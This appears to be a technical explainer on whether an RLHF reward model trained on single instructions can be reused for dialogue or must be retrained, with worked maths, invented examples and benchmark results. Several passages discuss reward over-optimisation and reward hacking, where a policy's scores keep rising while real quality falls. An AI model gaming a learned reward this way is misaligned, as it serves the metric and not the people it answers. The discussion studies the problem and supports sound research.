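# Reusing or retraining the reward model when RLHF moves from instruction following to dialogue

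## How a reward model is trained and used, and the choice that dialogue raises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. People compare answers from the model and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. They then train the first model, called the policy, to write answers that score well. The reward model replaces human readers, who could not keep up with the number of answers produced in training.

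Much of the early work on this method dealt with single instructions, in which a user asks for something like a summary or a short story and the model answers once. A chatbot replies within a conversation, where a good reply depends on what came before. A developer who already has a reward model for single instructions and now wants a chatbot can keep that reward model or retrain it on comparisons from dialogue. Few experiments have compared the two options, so much of the case for either has to start from how a reward model produces its scores and how training uses them.

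### From demonstrations to comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI recipe that later work builds on. It turned GPT-3, which simply continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The first step was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The resulting model was the policy's starting point.

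Next, OpenAI collected comparisons by having contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,207 training prompts yielded at least about ten times as many pairs as prompts. Most of the answers came from the supervised models, but some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning, since OpenAI could repeat the later steps with new comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so no reward model fitted to their choices could predict all of them.

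### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is a language model in which developers have replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. It takes a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and outputs a score *r(x, y)*. In a dialogue, the history (everything said before the reply) replaces the prompt.

A comparison records which of two replies a person preferred and leaves out by how much, so developers need a rule that links scores to preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It puts the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B at

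$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, with *w* for the reply that the person preferred and *l* for the other, it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

Suppose the reward model gives one reply a score of 2 and another a score of 1. Since the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first reply. The loss is 0.31 if the person preferred the first reply and 1.31 if they preferred the second. In the second case, the update lowers the first reply's score and raises the second's. The model predicts 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when the difference is 3.

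Scores of 10 and 9 would have given the same 73%, because only the difference between scores matters. As Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the predicted preferences or, under the training objective described below, the best policy. So nothing in the loss puts the scores of replies to different prompts, or at different points in a conversation, on a common scale.

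InstructGPT also provides some early evidence on how well a reward model generalizes beyond its training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out contractors with 69.6%, a small drop. They also used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so sharing a reward model between policies was ordinary practice from the start. The test with held-out contractors changed who compared the replies but not the kind of text that comes before a reply, which is what dialogue changes.

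### Training the policy against the score

With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where π is the policy and π_ref is the supervised model it started from. The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second subtracts a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The number β sets the exchange rate between the two: a large β holds the policy close to its start, and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score. For InstructGPT, β was 0.02.

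The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text in its comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the region where the reward model is accurate, and from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Too weak a penalty can lead to over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports this pattern in conversations, where the reward model's scores kept rising after measured quality had begun to fall.

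This protection makes sense in the original set-up because the comparisons consist of the supervised model's own answers to similar prompts, so a policy that stays near the supervised model also stays near what the reward model has seen. When the reward model is reused for dialogue, the policy starts from a model fine-tuned on conversations. The penalty then measures distance from that model, whose replies may already lie some way outside the old comparisons. A small KL divergence would therefore be weaker evidence than it was for InstructGPT that the policy is staying near what the reward model has seen. This is inferred from the formula and has not been measured.

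Developers have several ways to put the scores to work:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is the standard choice for the objective above. The policy writes replies, and training makes the ones that scored better than expected more likely, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive for large changes in a single update.
- Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes *n* replies to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.
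- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones and measuring both against the starting model.

In PPO, a separate network called the value function estimates the expected reward. Ouyang and colleagues initialized this network with the reward model's weights, so a developer who copies their set-up with an old reward model uses the old weights twice, once to score responses and once to initialize the value function.

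In standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, the prompt comes from a dataset, the policy writes one reply, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends; the reply doesn't affect the next prompt. A developer can train on dialogue with the same code by replacing the prompt with a conversation history. Developers still do much the same today. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes PPO-style training with a KL penalty on a mixture of multi-turn dialogues and single-turn prompts, although its reward model is generative and uses written rubrics as well as comparisons. An old reward model will return a score for any history it can take as input, so a developer can reuse it without noticing the choice between reusing and retraining it.

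### InstructGPT's prompts and ChatGPT's rankings

OpenAI faced this decision in 2022, when it followed InstructGPT with ChatGPT. InstructGPT's reward model had already been trained on some dialogue. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the customer prompts in the reward-model data by use, and the contractors labeled 8.4% as "chat" and 45.6% as open-ended generation. Customers supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 training prompts, so if the chat share was the same throughout, about 2,200 of them were chat. The contractors wrote the other 6,623 prompts, for which there is no such breakdown.

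The "chat" label was also applied loosely. The illustrative examples, which OpenAI's researchers made up to resemble real usage, are transcripts pasted into a text box with the last turn left open. One features a sarcastic chatbot named Marv and includes two finished exchanges before the question to be answered. Another sets up a conversation with an enlightened Buddha but contains only one user message, so the reply has no earlier exchange to fit. Chat prompts were still longer than most, averaging 386 tokens (word fragments) against 130 for generation prompts. InstructGPT's reward model was therefore trained on some dialogue, but only as a minority format, and part of that minority was not really dialogue.

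OpenAI (2022) wrote in its November post "Introducing ChatGPT" that it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. For supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with model-written suggestions to help them. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT dataset into dialogue format and mixed it with these new conversations.

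OpenAI collected new rankings to train the reward model. It took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives to it, and had trainers rank them. These are last-reply comparisons, because all the alternatives followed the same history. OpenAI then trained the policy with PPO and repeated the whole process several times.

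In the post, OpenAI gave little explanation of why it trained a new reward model for ChatGPT. It wrote that it "needed to collect comparison data" but did not say what would have gone wrong with the data or the reward model it already had. It also did not disclose whether the new model was trained on the InstructGPT rankings as well, or whether it started from the old model's weights. OpenAI reported no test of the new reward model against the old one, so ChatGPT's success does not show whether replacing the old one helped.

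Lambert gives a general reason that could explain why OpenAI treated comparisons and demonstrations differently. Comparisons work best when the replies come from the current family of models, because each family has its own style and the reward model has to tell good from bad among replies the policy will produce. Demonstrations don't have this restriction, because the policy only has to imitate them and a good answer is worth imitating whoever wrote it. OpenAI never gave this reason itself, and the preference for recent comparisons would apply to a new instruction-following model as much as to a chatbot.

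New rankings from dialogue did not give OpenAI a clean reward signal either. OpenAI said that ChatGPT was excessively wordy, and blamed this on over-optimisation and on trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive. It also said that the model tended to guess what an ambiguous request meant when it should have asked a clarifying question, but gave no cause for this.

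### Four choices

A developer who moves from instruction following to dialogue can reuse the reward model as it is or retrain it in one of three ways. The developer can continue training it on dialogue comparisons, which starts from the existing weights; train a new model on the old comparisons and dialogue comparisons together, which reuses the old data; or train a new model on dialogue comparisons alone, which uses neither.

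| Choice | Old weights | Old single-turn comparisons | New dialogue comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the model unchanged | Kept as they are | Only through the weights | None |
| Continue training it | Starting point | Only through the weights | Yes |
| New model, old and new data | Dropped | Yes | Yes |
| New model, dialogue data alone | Dropped | No | Yes |

Reusing a reward model gives a developer less control than reusing the comparisons it was trained on. A developer who has the comparisons can convert them to dialogue format, discard the poor ones, or change how much they count relative to new ones. None of this is possible with only the model's weights, so the developer has to accept whatever the model learned from the comparisons, useful or not.

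DPO has no separate reward model, so only the preference data can be carried over. In *TurnWise* (2026), for example, the preference training used the full existing set of comparisons for Olmo 3 7B, a model with openly available training data, and added synthetic multi-turn pairs. Reusing old data still causes distribution shift. When Rafailov and colleagues wanted to use public comparisons but did not have the model that wrote the answers, they first trained their starting model on the preferred answers to narrow the gap between the two models.

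Teams often choose between reusing and retraining a reward model based on budget and access to data, before they consider quality. Lambert says a smaller contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000, with delivery typically over six weeks, and that many new teams avoid the expense by using feedback from AI models or an off-the-shelf reward model. He also says that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. A team that downloads a reward model may therefore get its weights but not the comparisons it was trained on, in which case the team can't train a new one on the old and new data together.

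Two findings from the InstructGPT work offer hints about whether to continue training the old reward model or start a new one. Even a new reward model starts as a pretrained language model. Ouyang and colleagues tried three starting points (plain GPT-3, the supervised model, and a GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks) and got similar results from each. This makes it plausible that the starting weights matter less than the comparisons, but only plausible, since none of the three was an existing reward model. Ouyang and colleagues also found that a reward model overfits quickly when trained on the same comparisons more than once, and Lambert reports that a single pass is the usual practice. This is a reason for caution about continuing from the old weights and mixing in some old comparisons to preserve the model's skill on single instructions, since the model would be training on those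 comparisons for a second time.

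## What changes for the reward model when its input is a conversation

To score a reply in a conversation, a developer writes the history and then the reply as one text, with markers to show who said what, and gives it to the reward model. The typical reward model code in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, computes the score from the model's internal representation of the last token. That representation depends on all the tokens before it, so anything in the history can affect the score.

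A reward model trained only on single instructions will still output a score for a forty-message conversation, and the score doesn't show that the input was unfamiliar. The only hard limit is the maximum input length. If a conversation exceeds it, the developer has to cut part of the history, and the score can't reflect what was cut.

The same design can also learn from conversations. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used the same loss to train separate reward models on comparisons of Reddit summaries and of conversational replies. On held-out comparisons, the largest model for each task picked the reply people preferred 71.5% of the time and the summary they preferred 79.5% of the time. The difficulty with reusing a reward model therefore comes from the content of the comparisons it was trained on.

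### Four differences from a single instruction

The following examples are invented to illustrate what a reward model has to take into account in a conversation. They are not evidence of how often existing models fail to do so.

A conversation is longer than a single instruction, so the detail that determines which reply is better can be many messages back, whereas in a short prompt it is never far from the reply. Suppose a user planning a week of dinners mentions in her first message that her son is allergic to peanuts, and twenty messages later asks for a quick noodle recipe. One candidate reply is an excellent recipe for peanut noodles and the other is a plainer recipe without nuts. The second reply is better because of the allergy, but a reward model that gives too little weight to the first message will prefer the peanut noodles.

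The latest request may also make sense only with the history. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter, gets one of 400 words and writes "make it shorter". A 150-word version of the same letter is now a better reply than a new 500-word letter, even if the new one is the better letter. OpenAI's trainers tended to prefer longer answers, and a reward model that has learned this preference from single-turn comparisons could easily rank the 500-word letter higher.

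The conversation history includes the policy's own earlier replies, which may contain errors. Suppose a user asks what twelve tickets at £15 each cost, and the policy answers £160. The user then asks how much each of four friends owes. A reply of £40 is consistent with the conversation so far, but the correct reply is that the total should have been £180, so each friend owes £45. To score these two replies correctly, a reward model has to allow for errors in the earlier reply.

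A reward model could have learned the opposite from some of InstructGPT's training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write some prompts that consisted of an instruction and several query-response pairs. The responses were examples for the model to follow, so a reply that matched them was usually good. A reward model that learned to favour agreement with earlier responses would favour £40.

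The policy's earlier replies also add a new source of distribution shift. If the policy writes its side of the conversation during training, its earlier replies become part of the history, so both the history and the current reply can drift away from the reward model's training data.

Conversations also call for kinds of reply that a single instruction seldom does, such as the correction in the ticket example. Another is a clarifying question. If a user has pasted in two scripts, one that crashes and one that runs slowly, and writes "can you fix it?", asking which one is better than guessing. A third is a reply that keeps an earlier promise. Suppose a user halfway through a detective novel asks the policy not to give away the ending, and the policy agrees. When the user later asks why the butler left London, the fullest answer names the murderer. That answer would probably win a comparison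 that leaves out the history, but it should lose when the history includes the promise.

InstructGPT's data probably contained few comparisons that a clarifying question won, because Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and those are the prompts where a question is most likely to be the best reply. New comparisons do not necessarily fix this. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward model on rankings from dialogue, and ChatGPT still tended to guess at ambiguous requests. Part of a question's value also comes from the turns after it, which labelers have to imagine if they compare only the next replies.

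A theoretical result supports this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers a reward function learned in one environment and used in another. It notes that no guarantee is possible if the two environments lead to very different situations, and that the learned rewards then depend mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. How far this applies to a reused reward model depends on how much its old prompts resembled conversations. Last-reply comparisons would at least give the model examples of people's choices in the new situations, and could in principle cover all four differences.

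### What last-reply comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited last-reply comparisons would leave part of the reward model's output undetermined. Write *r(h, y)* for the score of reply *y* after history *h*. Now add to every score a number *c(h)* that depends on the history but is the same for all replies to it:

$$r'(h, y) = r(h, y) + c(h).$$

In a last-reply comparison both replies follow the same history, so

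$$r'(h, y_w) - r'(h, y_l) = r(h, y_w) + c(h) - r(h, y_l) - c(h) = r(h, y_w) - r(h, y_l).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore the same for both sets of scores.

Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons of this kind won't reveal the added number either, because the number doesn't affect accuracy. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) makes the related point that a set of candidate reward functions can reproduce people's true preferences exactly without containing the true reward function. The set may contain only a version of that function shifted by a different amount for each prompt.

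The undetermined constant matters more here than in other uses of the Bradley-Terry model because there is one for every history. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public ranking of 130 chatbots based on more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each chatbot took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which linked all the chatbots into one pool. This leaves only one undetermined constant, which a simple convention can fix. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes all the scores sum to zero.

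In reward modelling, by contrast, Sun and colleagues note that each reply typically appears in only one comparison. The two replies in a comparison usually answer the same prompt, so the data form many small, unconnected groups. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several answers per prompt, which made the groups larger but did not connect them. Its 33,207 training prompts could therefore have left 33,207 constants undetermined, one per prompt.

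In practice a reward model computes every score with the same weights, so similar histories tend to get similar constants, and the constants probably vary less from one history to another than the algebra allows. The comparisons still provide no direct evidence about what the constants should be. The constants depend on the model's starting weights and on how it generalises from the score differences it has learned.

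### Training on one reply at a time

The constants do not matter when a developer trains the policy on single replies to fixed histories. Rafailov and colleagues use a known formula for the policy that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid h) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid h)\, e^{r(h, y)/\beta}}{Z(h)}, \qquad Z(h) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid h)\, e^{r(h, y)/\beta}.$$

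The best policy gives each reply a probability equal to the starting model's probability times a factor that grows with the score, divided by *Z(h)* so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding *c(h)* to every score multiplies the numerator and *Z(h)* by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Best-of-n also picks the same reply, because all *n* replies follow the same history and so have the same constant added to their scores.

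The constants don't change which policy is optimal, but they can still make training harder. Rafailov and colleagues note that a term that depends only on the prompt can make the updates in methods such as PPO very noisy. The value function can absorb this term by learning the typical score after each history, though they add that it can be difficult to train. If a reused reward model gives erratic constants to unfamiliar histories, the value function has more to learn.

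### Adding scores over several turns

The constants no longer cancel when a developer trains the policy to maximise the total score of all the replies in a conversation. The policy's earlier replies help determine which history comes next, and therefore which constant is added to the total.

Suppose a conversation has two turns and the policy can open with reply *a* or reply *b*. The reward model scores *a* at 1.0 and *b* at 0.5. The best second reply scores 1.0 after *a* and 0.8 after *b*. Ignoring the KL penalty, opening with *a* gives the higher total, 2.0 against 1.3. Adding 3 to the score of every reply that follows *b* raises the total for *b* to 4.3, so opening with *b* becomes the better choice.

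| Scores | Opening | First reply | Best second reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *a* | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Original | *b* | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 added after *b* | *a* | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 added after *b* | *b* | 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

The change doesn't affect the training loss, because *a* still scores 0.5 higher than *b* and the differences between replies that follow *b* are the same as before. Yet a policy trained on the totals would now learn to open with *b*. The number 3 is only an example, and any number above 0.7 would reverse the order.

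This problem affects both retrained and reused reward models. New last-reply comparisons can correct the score differences between replies to the same history, but they still don't determine the constant added to all of that history's scores. The problem also affects other uses that compare scores across histories, such as keeping only the highest-scoring conversations for fine-tuning.

Some changes to the scores are harmless even over a whole conversation. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ at each step by

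$$\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t),$$

where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, here to each history. When the scores are added up, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the first and last remain. The last must be zero, a condition that *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states explicitly. All conversations with the same opening message then change by the same amount, so their order is preserved. According to a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues, which *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) restates, only changes of this form guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Others may happen to do no harm: adding 0.5 after *b* would still leave *a* ahead by 2.0 to 1.8.

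In the example, adding 3 after *b* would have been harmless if the score of *b* itself had fallen by 3, from 0.5 to −2.5, because the total would still have been 1.3. But *b* would then have scored 3.5 below *a* instead of 0.5 below, which the comparisons between *a* and *b* would have contradicted. Last-reply comparisons therefore rule out this harmless change but allow the harmful one, in which the score of *b* stays at 0.5.

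### Why normalising the scores does not help

Developers often normalise a reward model's scores before training. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their reward model's scores by a single number, chosen so that the answers written by contractors scored 0 on average. Such a shift cannot correct errors that differ between conversation histories. In the example, subtracting the same number from every score lowers both two-turn totals equally, so *b* still leads by 2.3.

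Summing the scores of individual replies can also cause a problem when conversations vary in length. Suppose one conversation solves the user's problem in two replies that score 1.0 each, and another takes five replies that score 0.6 each. The longer conversation wins by 3.0 to 2.0. Subtracting 0.5 from every score makes the shorter one win by 1.0 to 0.5, even though it doesn't change the reward model's predictions about which of two last replies is better.

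*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect in a grid world where an agent loses a point for each step until it reaches a goal. If each step instead earns a point, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. The paper reports that, without a correction, reward learning performed catastrophically in grid worlds of this kind, with both simulated and human preferences. The tasks were far simpler than dialogue, but the arithmetic is the same for any sum of scores over a variable number of steps. The paper also shows that comparisons of single steps contain no information about how much later rewards should count relative to earlier ones.

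A developer could instead normalise the scores separately for each history. Eisenstein and colleagues did something close to this when they combined the scores of several reward models. Since each model might have settled on different constants, taking the median or minimum of their scores would have been meaningless. They added a small penalty to the training loss:

$$\eta \left( r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l) \right)^2,$$

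where *x* is the prompt or history and η is a small positive number. This pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero without changing the difference between them, which makes scores from different reward models comparable.

Centring each pair of scores on zero does not make different histories comparable, because it removes how good or bad the pair is overall. Suppose the second replies after *a* score 1.0 and 0.9, and those after *b* score 0.8 and −0.8. After centring, the best second reply scores 0.05 after *a* and 0.8 after *b*, while the opening replies *a* and *b* score 0.25 and −0.25. The totals are 0.30 for *a* and 0.55 for *b*, so *b* wins again, this time because centring removed the information that both continuations of *a* were good.

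### Comparisons between different histories

The missing information has to come from judgements that connect different histories. Suppose people compare the best second reply after *a* with the best second reply after *b*, each shown with its own history. The original scores of 1.0 and 0.8 predict that people will choose the reply after *a* 55% of the time. Adding a constant 3 to the scores after *b* lowers that prediction to 6%. If people actually choose the reply after *a* 55% of the time, the added constant raises the average loss for this comparison from 0.69 to 1.60, so training would reduce the constant.

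Each such comparison links two previously separate groups of replies. With 1,000 histories, at least 999 well-placed comparisons would be needed to leave only one constant free, and more in practice because people's choices are noisy. The reward model's shared weights could reduce this number, since what it learns about one pair of histories may carry over to similar ones.

Sun and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that comparing only answers to the same prompt has no inherent advantage. But their account of annotators' disagreements concerns two answers to one prompt. When the prompts differ, annotators' choices could also depend on which topic interests them more. It is also odd to ask annotators whether a good apology in one conversation is better than a good recipe in another.

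Asking which of two conversations went better is more natural, especially if both begin with the same message. In the example, the original totals imply that people will prefer the conversation that opens with *a* 67% of the time, while the changed totals imply 9%, so comparing whole conversations would also provide evidence against the added constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete sequences determine the reward function, except for the rewards of steps that can never occur and harmless changes of the Φ kind with one shared starting value. Their proof assumes unlimited data and people whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a real set of comparisons would determine the constants only approximately.

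Training on ratings of individual replies is another way to fix the constants. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on such ratings, for example of toxicity or factual accuracy, have no free constant, because each rating places a reply on a fixed scale. This works across a conversation only if people apply the scale the same way regardless of what came before the reply.

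## How accurately existing reward models judge dialogue

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the reply that people preferred. Random guessing gets 50%, and disagreement between annotators keeps even a very good reward model well below 100%. A developer considering reuse would want to compare the same reward model's accuracy on single instructions and on conversations, with the same annotators, topics and source of replies, but in the published tests several of these changed at once.

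### Meta's cross-tests

*Llama 2* (2023), on Meta's family of chat models, has the most detailed early figures. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the chat model, and marked how much better their choice was. The multi-turn examples are last-reply comparisons. Meta listed its collection beside the public datasets of the time:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average turns | Average tokens per example |
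|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | 3.0 | 252 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | 3.0 | 153 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | 1.0 | 371 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 | 237 |
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 | 1.0 | 440 |
| Stanford SHP | 74,882 | 1.0 | 338 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.0 | 123 |
| Meta | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 799 |

Nearly nine in ten of the public comparisons had no earlier conversation. Public data still leaned this way when *MUSIC* (2025) described a dataset used to train several leading reward models as mostly single-turn pairs, plus conversations that differ only in the final turn.

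Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. It used them to test its own two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and two public ones. SteamSHP-XL came from the researchers behind Stanford's SHP dataset, and the other from Open Assistant, an open-source chatbot project. Meta also asked GPT-4 to pick the better of the two replies. The figures are percentages of correct choices:

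| Test set | SteamSHP-XL | Open Assistant | GPT-4 | Meta helpfulness model | Meta safety model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Helpfulness | 52.8 | 53.8 | 58.6 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Meta Safety | 43.8 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.8 | 67.7 | – | 72.0 | 55.4 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 34.2 | 68.4 | – | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 54.7 | 71.7 | – | 75.5 | 71.7 |
| Stanford SHP | 75.7 | 55.0 | – | 80.0 | 65.2 |

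On Meta's helpfulness test, the two public models did little better than guessing, and Meta's own helpfulness model beat them by about ten points. The other rows make it doubtful that the move to multi-turn dialogue explains this gap. Both public models scored about 67% on Anthropic Helpful, whose dialogues average three turns, and Open Assistant's model did almost as badly on SHP, which has no earlier turns, as on Meta's conversations.

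SteamSHP-XL scored 66.8% on Anthropic Helpful but only 34.2% on Anthropic Harmless, although the two sets have the same number of turns. On Harmless, it usually preferred the reply the annotators had rejected, probably because it had learned to favour replies that answer the question, while the Harmless annotators favoured replies that avoided harm. Meta's annotators followed Meta's own guidelines, so part of the gap on Meta's tests may also come from a different idea of a good reply.

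Familiarity with the data could explain more of the difference in accuracy. Developers outside Meta could train on Anthropic's public dialogues but not on Meta's. The replies in Meta's tests came from Llama 2-Chat, and Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the same model. Meta also included public comparisons in the reward models' training data, which helped them on the public tests too.

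SteamSHP-XL and Open Assistant's model also used much smaller base models than Meta's largest, which had 70 billion parameters, and Meta found that larger reward models were generally more accurate for the same amount of data. GPT-4 was not trained on Meta's comparisons, but it scored 58.6% on the helpfulness test, about halfway between Open Assistant's model and Meta's. GPT-4 had an advantage because it was given both replies together, while the reward models scored each one separately.

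Meta's helpfulness test was also hard for Meta's own helpfulness model, which did better on all four public sets in the table, partly because the test has many near-ties. The model agreed with the annotators 80.7% of the time when they called their choice "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time when they called it "negligibly better" or were unsure. A model's overall accuracy on a test set therefore depends heavily on the share of near-ties.

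These cross-tests show that a reward model can be close to useless on another developer's conversations, but not how much of the loss comes from the conversations having several turns. Meta was more concerned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the chat model's replies change, and it collected new comparisons before each round of training. A reward model trained on dialogue can lose accuracy in this way too.

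### Accuracy on long inputs

The effect of the number of turns is hard to isolate, partly because conversations grow longer with each turn. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of length using documents. Its benchmark, Long-RewardBench, has 1,000 pairs of responses and 900 sets of responses to rank, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The seven tasks include answering questions about documents, summarising them, citing sources, and working with code.

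Language models wrote the responses. Automatic measures, rather than people, were used to label which response was better, with each measure suited to its task, such as word overlap with a reference summary. To make the differences clear, Tang and colleagues often degraded the input for one response, for example by removing the document that contained the answer or cutting off part of the text.

A controlled test covered two tasks, answering questions about a single document and reasoning over a long synthetic text, with 150 items in each of seven length bands. The four models tested were all generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of producing a score. Most did well on items shorter than 1,000 tokens, and the best, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, got nearly every document question right. At 4,000 tokens all four scored below 50%, and none consistently scored above that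 at greater lengths. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning task at 128,000 tokens.

Random guessing between two responses should be right about half the time, so a score of 0% suggests that the model had stopped producing usable verdicts. Tang and colleagues found that, on long inputs, the models often broke the required output format, ignored the context, or wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict. A standard reward model always outputs a number, so it can't make the formatting mistake. Two such models did better on the full set of pairs. Weighted by the number of pairs in each task, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 72% and GRM-Llama3-8B about 56%. These averages combine all lengths, so they don't show whether accuracy fell as inputs grew.

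On the wider range of tasks, the effect of length also differed between generative models. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 74.9% at 4,000 tokens to 36.5% at 128,000, while Qwen2.5-72B rose from 61.4% to 80.8%. The drop below 50% at 4,000 tokens, which was found for four models on two tasks, is therefore not a general limit on reward models.

Token length is also an unreliable measure of the number of turns. A single instruction can exceed 20,000 tokens if the user pastes in a contract, while thirty short messages may total fewer than 1,000. In Meta's list, the single-turn StackExchange examples average 440 tokens, and Anthropic's three-turn helpfulness dialogues average only 252. Meta's own examples average 3.9 turns and 799 tokens, which is within the length range where most of the generative models did well.

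A short conversation can also be hard to judge, since a mistake in an earlier reply or a change of request takes few tokens. The *LongRM* tests help show whether a reward model can use a detail from far back in the context, such as the peanut allergy in the earlier example, but their contexts are mostly source material, not exchanges with a user. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026) is closer to dialogue, with a task built from multi-turn conversations. It tests how well reward models judge a system's stored memory of the dialogue, and groups its pairs by whether the rejected side's answer was correct, not by which reply people preferred.

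### Accuracy at later turns

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *INTERMT*, collected 32,459 human preference annotations on conversations that mix text and images. Language models wrote both sides of the conversations, starting from 15,604 opening questions. Annotators rated and compared individual turns, then whole conversations.

Chen and colleagues used the annotations to train judge models, which work as reward models, in two ways. In what they call prefix preference, the model learns from comparisons of last replies. In chain-based preference, it learns from comparisons of whole conversations that begin with the same question. Both use the Bradley-Terry loss. Models trained on last replies predicted human preferences better than models trained on whole conversations did, and the latter models often missed finer distinctions.

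Chen and colleagues then trained judge models on comparisons from only the first few turns and tested them on later ones, keeping the amount of data and computation the same. Models trained on more of the early turns were more accurate at any given later turn. The benefit shrank as the conversation went on, which they attribute partly to early turns becoming less relevant.

This result gives some support to both reuse and retraining. Preferences learned from early turns carried over to later ones, so a reward model trained on single instructions may keep some of its value in dialogue. But training on a wider range of turns improved accuracy even with the same amount of data, which suggests that dialogue comparisons can improve accuracy in ways that more single-turn comparisons would not.

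Models without training on these annotations did much worse. Chen and colleagues asked five general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to choose between pairs of turns and pairs of conversations. Averaged over the criteria, the models agreed with the human choices between 50% and 55% of the time. They agreed between 49.6% and 52.2% of the time on which reply better fitted the earlier conversation. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the results are a reason to compare a general-purpose model's judgements with people's before using it to check a reward model.

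### The missing experiment

A direct test of reuse would train two reward models from the same initial weights, one on single-turn comparisons and the other on an equal number of dialogue comparisons. The same annotators would label both sets, and the same policy would generate the replies. Both models would then be tested on the same human-labelled conversations. No published experiment on text dialogue appears to have done this.

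The turn test by Chen and colleagues comes closest. It includes models trained only on first turns, holds the amount of data constant, and uses human labels. However, its conversations include images, and language models wrote the user's side, so the size of the effect may be different when people type to a chatbot.

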